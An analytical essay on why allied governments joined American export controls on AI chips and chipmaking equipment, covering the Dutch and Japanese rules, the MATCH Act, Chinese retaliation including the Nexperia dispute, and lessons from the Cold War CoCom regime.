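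Time could also help negotiations. CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don't Work* accepts that controls may buy time and calls for renewed dialogue with China. Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement to limit AI development while both countries build safety systems, but expect it to be fragile. Beijing would have more reason to accept limits if it expected to fall further behind than if it expected its own factories to close the gap, in which case it would have more reason to wait. An American negotiator who thinks the controls will become less effective should therefore seek a deal soon, while China is still short of chips.

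## Why allied governments joined the controls on chipmaking equipment

American companies could not have kept advanced chipmaking machines from China by themselves. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell many of the machines that deposit thin layers on a chip, etch them and measure the result, but no American company makes lithography machines for advanced chips. ASML makes every EUV machine. It also makes most immersion machines, which are DUV machines that print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Nikon, in Japan, makes the other immersion machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, supplies about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop the pattern afterwards.

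Tokyo Electron also competes with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition, so it could have taken many of the orders that the October 2022 rule made the two American companies refuse. A legal commentary on JD Supra suggested that the American rules could have set China's chip industry back a decade, but that China might have recovered within a couple of years with Dutch and Japanese help.

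The United States can apply its law to some foreign machines. Besides the foreign direct product rule, it has a "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign goods if American parts exceed a set share of their value, usually 25% for sales to China. American citizens anywhere in the world also need permission to support advanced chipmaking in China. In December 2022 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in a letter that the new American rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022).

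That left many machines that only the Dutch and Japanese governments could clearly restrict. According to TechHQ's *Chip war*, they reached a deal with Washington in January 2023, but neither revealed any follow-up until March.

### The Dutch government's reasons

On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher announced controls on ASML's most advanced immersion machines in another letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The government had three goals:

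- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent undesirable strategic dependence in the long term;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

The first goal matches the American military reason for the controls. The other two are partly economic. The goal of technological leadership could justify either withholding machines or selling them, because a Chinese toolmaker can learn from an ASML machine, but sales to Chinese customers also help pay for ASML's research.

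The Dutch minister, Schreinemacher, mentioned neither China nor AI in the March letter. When a member of parliament asked why the letter did not name China, Schreinemacher replied that Dutch export policy is country-neutral (Eppink and Schreinemacher 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Officials judge each application separately, but they do consider the destination.

Under EU law, a member state may add its own controls to the common European list only for public security or human rights, so the Dutch government could not have required licences just to protect ASML's lead. When the rule came out in June, Schreinemacher said the government had acted "on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023)). The explanatory note in the official gazette emphasises advanced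 weapons and the need to check who will use each machine, and refers vaguely to other long-term risks to the security of the Netherlands and its allies (the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023)).

The rule was narrow. It estimates the finest detail that a lithography machine can print as

0.25 × wavelength of the light / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. With light of 193 nm, a good machine without immersion has an aperture of about 0.93 and a result of 52 nm. An immersion machine has an aperture of 1.35 and a result of 36 nm. The limit of 45 nm therefore covers only immersion machines. To need a licence, a machine also had to align each new layer with the one below to within 1.5 nm, which left out ASML's older immersion models. The government expected about 20 licence applications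 a year for all the equipment in the rule. In ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company said it did not expect a material effect.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to older immersion lithography machines by raising the alignment limit to 2.4 nm (Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024)). From April 2025 it also required licences for more deposition, measuring and inspection equipment, and for upgrades that let a controlled lithography machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour (Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025)). It gave the same military reason for both amendments.

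In November 2025 some of these controls, including those on the most accurate immersion machines, became part of the common European list, according to the Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025). The Dutch government had hoped for wider agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. But the group decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a proposal.

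### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan's trade ministry announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, and they took effect that July. The controls cover more production steps than the first Dutch rule did, including cleaning, etching and inspection. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan wanted to prevent military use and did not have any particular country in mind.

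Japan's rules name no country as a target, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for sales to 42 countries and regions, and China is not among them. Japan could therefore restrict sales to China without publicly treating its largest trading partner as an adversary.

Taiwan faces a direct military threat from China, so it has more reason than most countries to limit what Chinese factories can make. It pledged early to support the American rules. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations, along with about 600 others from countries including Russia and Iran. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to supply them. The trade authority cited arms proliferation and other national security concerns. TSMC had stopped knowingly supplying Huawei in 2020, so the listing mattered more for smaller companies that sold materials or helped build factories.

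South Korea's main concern has been its own companies. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need American machines. Washington exempted both companies from the 2022 rule and made the exemption open-ended in 2023, but later replaced it with yearly approvals, beginning with 2026. Because its largest companies depend on these approvals, South Korea has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever it thinks about Chinese AI.

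### What the absence of AGI means

The Dutch letters and rules do not mention AGI, and Japanese and Taiwanese officials did not give it as a reason. The December 2022 letter mentions AI only to describe what the American rules restricted. Even the American bill that would force allies to do more opens with a claim that one can accept without expecting AGI, that applications such as AI are "transforming military affairs and the balance of power" (U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026)).

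Some allied officials may worry about AGI without saying so publicly. Schreinemacher's December letter had a confidential annex, and European law encourages ministers to describe their reasons in terms of security. But ministers have to defend the costs of the controls to their parliaments, and they have done so by citing weapons, dependence and technological leadership. If American officials began to justify the controls only by citing a race to AGI, a Dutch minister who doubted that AGI was near would struggle to justify them to ASML's employees.

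Evidence that China mainly wants to apply AI, rather than race toward AGI, would not weaken most of the allies' case for the controls. China's armed forces would still want better chips, and Europe would still not want to depend on Chinese ones. But the allies' reasons support a more limited policy than Washington wants. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in May 2026 that export control is not an export ban (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). To justify refusing chipmaking machines to all of China, American officials would have to persuade the Dutch that chips for ordinary Chinese companies also strengthen China's armed forces.

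### How much American pressure explains

The Dutch cabinet adopted its three goals on 18 December 2020, nearly two years before the American chip rule. This suggests that it had its own reasons for controlling chipmaking machines. But American officials had already pressed it to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC in 2019, and it did not restrict immersion machines until after the deal of January 2023. The goals help to explain why the Dutch could accept the American request, which probably determined when they acted.

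American law also put pressure on allied governments. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over some older immersion machines that the Dutch rule did not cover, if they contained any American parts and were going to certain advanced factories in China. It exempted machines from countries with an equivalent control. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines from Washington when it extended its own rule in September 2024. It gave up little, because ASML already had to obey the American rule.

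In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but again made exemptions, this time for machines from the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea and Taiwan did not receive the same exemption. Allies that write their own controls can therefore keep American officials from deciding what their companies can export.

But American pressure has not always worked. Allied companies continued to service advanced machines in China despite what Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* calls significant diplomatic pressure from the Biden administration. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan allow this even for types of machines that their companies can no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same work.

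### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to remove the difference between American and allied restrictions. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that they introduced the bill in the House on 2 April and that the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it three weeks later. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that Chinese buyers use front companies to evade bans on specific organisations.

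According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the original bill would give American agencies 60 days to identify the machines and factories it covers. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with supplier countries, above all the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the department would have to apply American controls to the allies' machines. A June version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require a report to Congress on the negotiations within 120 days of enactment.

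Congress has since narrowed the bill. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a version that would bar foreign companies from selling to certain factories of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Foreign companies would need licences to service machines in those factories, but officials would no longer have to deny applications by default.

The MATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed it and other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval Congress needed to attach them to the annual defence bill. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported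 that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027.

The Dutch government has lobbied hard against the US bid to curb ASML's exports. Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress in June, and called it "exceptional" for a minister to take such concerns to Congress (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). In November, a Dutch spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington in the second week of December.

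Dutch agreement with Washington's reasons for the controls matters, even though ASML's American parts, subsidiaries and staff give the United States a great deal of power over the company. Dutch customs officers inspect exports from the Netherlands, and an unwilling government may share less intelligence or look less hard for violations. Forcing ASML to comply also gives the company and its suppliers a reason to replace American parts over time. A threat may produce a quick agreement, but the controls would probably last longer if the allies believed in them. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill's breadth and approach to diplomacy raise serious questions for European allies.

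### What allied companies stand to lose

China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its Chinese business brought in about €27 billion over the past three years, according to Digital Pakistan. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. The narrower version of the bill should cost ASML less because it leaves the company some Chinese customers. Tokyo Electron is even more exposed, because it earned roughly two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025.

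The existing controls have cost ASML much less than these figures might suggest. China's share of its revenue was only about 14% in 2022, before the Dutch rule, and then rose sharply as Chinese factories bought large numbers of the machines they could still legally buy. The allies have therefore accepted controls while their companies' Chinese sales were growing, and have not yet shown that they would accept controls that caused a large loss.

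Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument. The argument is stronger for simple machines, where Chinese toolmakers have advanced most, than for advanced lithography.

### Chinese retaliation and Nexperia

Within two weeks of the March 2023 letter, a Dutch newspaper reported that China had warned the government over ASML. In her reply to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *China* (2023), Schreinemacher again described the controls as country-neutral. China still responded on 3 July, three days after the Dutch published their rule, by announcing export licences for gallium and germanium. These applied to exports to every country, so allied manufacturers had to worry about supplies too.

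Japan has faced more specific threats. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals it needed for cars.

A Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them, and China has announced a list of foreign organisations that help carry out such laws. The MATCH Act could therefore force ASML to choose between breaking American law and risking a place on that list. Sjoerdsma (2026) described the decree to parliament in June but would not speculate about its effects on Dutch companies.

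The dispute over Nexperia showed how quickly China can hurt an ally's industry. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the American Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block the company's decisions. He attributes the intervention to specific actions by Nexperia's chief executive (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

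Four days after the order, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of its chips. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November.

American policy was part of the background to the Dutch order on Nexperia, although Nexperia doesn't make AI chips and the order was not an export control. The day before the order, BIS had extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed organisations, including Nexperia. Dutch court records show that American officials said in June that the company would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

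Trump and Xi then made a truce in which Washington suspended its rule on affiliates and, according to the White House, Beijing agreed to let Nexperia's exports resume. This settled part of a Dutch dispute in talks that the Dutch did not attend. The dispute also warned European governments that losing cheap imported chips could do more immediate damage than losing sales of advanced machines.

### Selling chips while asking allies to withhold machines

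Since January 2026, Washington has allowed Nvidia to apply to sell H200 chips to China, while members of Congress are asking allies to restrict maintenance of old chipmaking machines there. These policies can be consistent, because a government that wants China to stay dependent on American chips might sell it the chips but withhold the machines for making them.

Allies have little reason to like that strategy. Nvidia would earn money in China and the American government would take 25%, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gave up sales so that Chinese factories could not compete with Nvidia.

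If the aim is to limit military use, selling China the chips also undermines the allies' restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Selling millions of H200s would have cancelled out much of the benefit of those restrictions, and Beijing, not Washington, prevented the sales.

Allies also can't be sure how long Washington will keep a control in place. Capstone says the White House has become more conciliatory toward China while Congress has become tougher. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing Chinese factories and Washington then relaxed its own rules in the next trade deal, ASML might already have lost those customers to Chinese suppliers.

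So far this uncertainty has not led the allies to abandon their existing controls. Sjoerdsma said in May 2026 that the Netherlands generally shared its partners' security concerns, even as he opposed the MATCH Act. The Dutch government's main public objection has been to American control over Dutch exports, which it would probably oppose even if the United States allowed no chip sales to China. But inconsistent American policy makes it harder for allied governments to justify new sacrifices to their parliaments and companies.

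The other chip bills before Congress would reduce the inconsistency but not remove it. According to Faisal, one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 could still go to China case by case.

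## What the Cold War controls on technology show

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to limit sales of weapons and advanced industrial goods to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. CoCom's members often disagreed about what they could safely sell, and they settled most of these disagreements in the committee. They justified the controls as a way to keep their weapons ahead of Soviet ones indefinitely, not as a way to win a race to a single invention.

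### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. By 1989 it had 17, including Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. No treaty bound them. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly.

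CoCom's members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which included machine tools and computers. Members needed the committee's permission to sell the most sensitive goods on it. They could sell some of the other goods in limited quantities, and they could sell the rest if they reported the sale and tracked how the buyer used the goods.

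A company that wanted an exception applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Decisions had to be unanimous, but few requests failed. In 1977 CoCom refused 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet American companies received about half of the exceptions CoCom approved in the 1970s, probably because they led the world in computers. Europeans thought it hypocritical that the United States was the strictest member but asked for the most exceptions.

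CoCom could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the rules through its own laws. At first, aid gave the United States a great deal of leverage. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in American aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington cut off aid to countries that broke the embargo, though Washington never did. American aid shrank during the 1950s, but the allies stayed in CoCom, and most of the officials interviewed in 1979 still found it useful.

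CoCom disbanded in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members and does not name any country as a target. The members share information and a control list, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom.

### Weapons or the whole Soviet economy?

All the members wanted to keep military technology from the Soviet armed forces, but they disagreed about whether to weaken the Soviet economy as well. According to *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988), American officials initially wanted economic warfare. But Western Europe needed Eastern goods to rebuild, and countries exposed to a Soviet attack, such as Norway and Denmark, were wary of its risks.

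The Korean War brought the allies closer to the American view, and the industrial list roughly tripled between 1949 and 1951. In 1954, after pressure from Britain, CoCom cut the number of embargoed items from 270 to 167. In return for the cuts, the allies agreed to enforce the shorter list better.

The broader aim returned in the 1970s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes the Bucy Report of 1976, which persuaded the Pentagon to focus more on manufacturing know-how than on finished products. The report argued that even commercial computers should be controlled, because their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

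The closest Cold War parallel to restricting chip exports to a China that mainly wants to apply AI is probably the argument for controlling ordinary computers. A country whose offices and factories use computers well has more people who can put them to military use. But this argument has no obvious limit, since it applies to almost any useful machine. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* wrote, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places".

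### Britain's break over China in 1957

During the Korean War the allies adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the "China differential". It widened in 1954, when they shortened the list of controlled goods for the Soviet Union but not the one for China. Western companies could then sell the Soviet Union some machines that they could not sell to China, and the Soviet Union could send them on to China.

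The allies increasingly used exceptions to get around the stricter list. Kalijarvi reported that the value of requests to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $79 million in 1956, and warned that the dispute could divide the United States from Britain and France (*Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, 1957). In April 1957, the British ambassador told Washington that more than 100 members of Parliament, from both sides of the House, had backed a motion deploring the damage to British exports (Caccia, *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*).

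Talks in May failed. France proposed ending the differential within a year, while the United States offered to lift controls on many goods if the others tightened controls on the rest. The United States later accepted a compromise that most members supported, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard (1957)). Lloyd expected most of the other members to follow, and the differential ended that year.

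Britain's decision gave China little that it could not already get, because the differential had mainly made China's trade more expensive. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimated that China would save about $35 million a year if every member except the United States dropped the differential. That was about 9% of China's recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. The savings would come from cheaper transport and from no longer paying extra for smuggled goods or for rubber from countries outside the embargo.

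China had also pressed Japan by refusing to sell it coal and iron ore, much as it has more recently used rare earths as leverage. Even President Eisenhower said a few days after Lloyd's announcement that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential, according to an editor's note to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (Macmillan, 1957). The United States nevertheless kept its own total embargo. The CIA thought its main effect was to deny China the American market, since China could buy nearly all American products, or their equivalents, elsewhere.

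### Why Soviet computers lagged

The Soviet Union built some good computers of its own design. But in the late 1960s its leaders and their East European allies decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of American computers announced in 1964. All the machines in the family could run the same programs, so a successful copy would give Soviet users access to a huge amount of existing software. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling a successor.

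Copying left the Soviet Union behind even when it obtained the original. Suppose a country takes six years to copy a chip and put it into production, while the leader doubles the performance of its chips every two years. By the time the copy is ready, the leader's newest chip is eight times as fast. If export controls delay getting a sample by a year, the gap grows to about eleven times. In this example, slow copying accounts for six years of the lag and the controls for one.

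Lind and Mastanduno likewise blame the lag mainly on the Soviet economic system. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying a new technology could make them miss them. The armed forces had the best engineers and equipment, but few of their advances reached civilian industry. At one chemical plant built with British equipment, managers made the exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and how many turns to make.

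The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of foreign technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to acquire it, around 60 of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The Pentagon calculated from documents supplied by a Soviet defector that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The former head of the Pentagon's export control effort had earlier estimated that controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Both estimates came from people with a stake in strict controls, and neither separates the effect of the controls from that of Soviet inefficiency.

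### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track. To cut one, a milling machine has to move along several axes at once, and CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB looked for such machines in Japan. Toshiba Machine, which was half-owned by the electronics company Toshiba, had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

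King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the sale worked. Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million but told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them and told its government that the computers were for less capable machines. Both governments approved the exports. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for another $10.7 million, and these were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

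American officials confronted Japan about the sale in 1986. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account by a CIA officer, Japan repeatedly denied it before admitting the violation in mid-1987. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, and two executives of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Congress imposed its own sanctions in August 1988 over the objections of the Reagan administration, which wanted to work with the allies to improve CoCom.

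Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Even the lowest is over 30 times what the Soviets paid for the machines, but such a wide range shows how little anyone knew about the size of the damage. Some people who used the evidence also had other aims. The CIA officer writes that Defense Department officials leaked the evidence to win more money for submarines, while others used it to stoke anger about the trade deficit with Japan.

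The scandal improved enforcement, at least for a time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported a year later that Japan had tightened its controls considerably and that companies feared breaking the law.

### Did CoCom work, and what did it cost?

Whether CoCom worked depends on what it was supposed to achieve. It clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal of the United States. It may have helped the West keep a lead in military technology, though Lind and Mastanduno find its effect hard to separate from other causes. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who judged the embargo "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* is more positive, concluding that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" although officials complained about it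 constantly.

CoCom seems to have worked best in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. As relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, the members asked for many more exceptions. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The Nixon administration let one American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

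The best-known study of the costs came from the US National Academies in 1987. Lew Allen, a former air force chief of staff, led the panel, which also included a former defence secretary. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* explains that the panel had unusually good access to government licence files. The panel estimated that strict American controls had reduced companies' sales by $9.3 billion in 1985 and left the economy with 188,000 fewer jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the panel found the controls had not significantly improved national security.

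Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology was costing Western defence budgets $20–50 billion a year, a figure quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*. The two estimates measure different things. The Pentagon's covers technology that the Soviets got despite the controls, so it is of little use for estimating how much the controls had saved.

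The panel did not recommend abandoning the controls, and Allen said the panel was not calling for more technology to flow to the East. It wanted the United States to ease its rules until they matched those of its allies. A common complaint about CoCom was that when the allies didn't share an American rule, an American company could lose a sale and the buyer could still get the product elsewhere. In 1978, President Carter stopped an American company from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and the contract eventually went to a French company.

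### How China differs from the Soviet Union

China has far more economic weight than the Soviet Union had, so it can do much more harm by retaliating. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of the CoCom countries' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes the Cold War controls as a success but argues that they worked much better because the Soviet and Chinese economies were so isolated.

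China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it gets. Its companies compete for customers at home and abroad, so they gain by adopting a new technology quickly, whereas a Soviet manager who did so risked missing a quota. Chinese companies now dominate the world markets for batteries and solar cells. This difference matters especially if China is focused on applications, because the Soviet Union was worst at spreading technology through its economy. If CoCom owed much of its apparent success to Soviet inefficiency, similar controls will probably achieve less against China.

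The United States and its allies are better placed to control supply now than they were during the Cold War. European officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a communist buyer could nearly always find another supplier. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the controlled goods and never joined CoCom, and France could supply milling machines when Japan would not. China cannot buy equivalents of ASML's EUV machines or the best American AI chips elsewhere, so a few governments can control the supply if they agree.

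Controls also differ in how many items have to leak before they fail. Eight milling machines were enough to equip a shipyard for years. A company training a leading AI model needs thousands of times as many chips and has to replace them as better ones appear, so chip controls can still work despite a good deal of smuggling. Chipmaking equipment is more like the milling machines. One lithography machine can print chips for many years, so a few illegal or badly judged sales can do lasting damage.

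### Which lessons apply today

The case for short lists is stronger now than it was in the Cold War, because trade with China is worth much more to the allies than trade with the Soviet bloc was. The 1954 bargain, in which the allies enforced the controls better once there were fewer of them, could work again for advanced lithography machines and large quantities of the best AI chips. But lists tend to grow. Lind and Mastanduno quote a former Biden official who fought every day "to restrict the size of the yard" against pressure from the armed forces and other agencies.

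The allies also need to agree on what the controls are for. In 1957, Britain accepted controls on China but objected to making them stricter than those it applied to the Soviet Union. A worse quarrel followed in the early 1980s, when the United States punished the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland and extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union. The MATCH Act risks the same reaction because it could bind Dutch and Japanese companies in a similar way.

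CoCom reviewed its lists every three or four years, which would be much too slow for AI chips. Its practice of removing items as well as adding them is still worth copying, because once Chinese factories can make a chip in large numbers, a ban on selling it mostly costs American companies money. Scheduled reviews would also make it harder to change the rules in the middle of a trade negotiation.

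It is less clear that the allies should found a new CoCom, as the lawyer Kevin Wolf and the analyst Emily Weinstein have proposed. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, whereas the gap between the American rules of 2022 and the Dutch and Japanese ones gave Chinese companies time to stockpile machines. But Lind and Mastanduno think a formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some might refuse. The original members avoided that problem by keeping CoCom informal and secret. Japan and the Netherlands similarly write controls that don't name China, and they could agree on common dates for these rules without founding an organisation.
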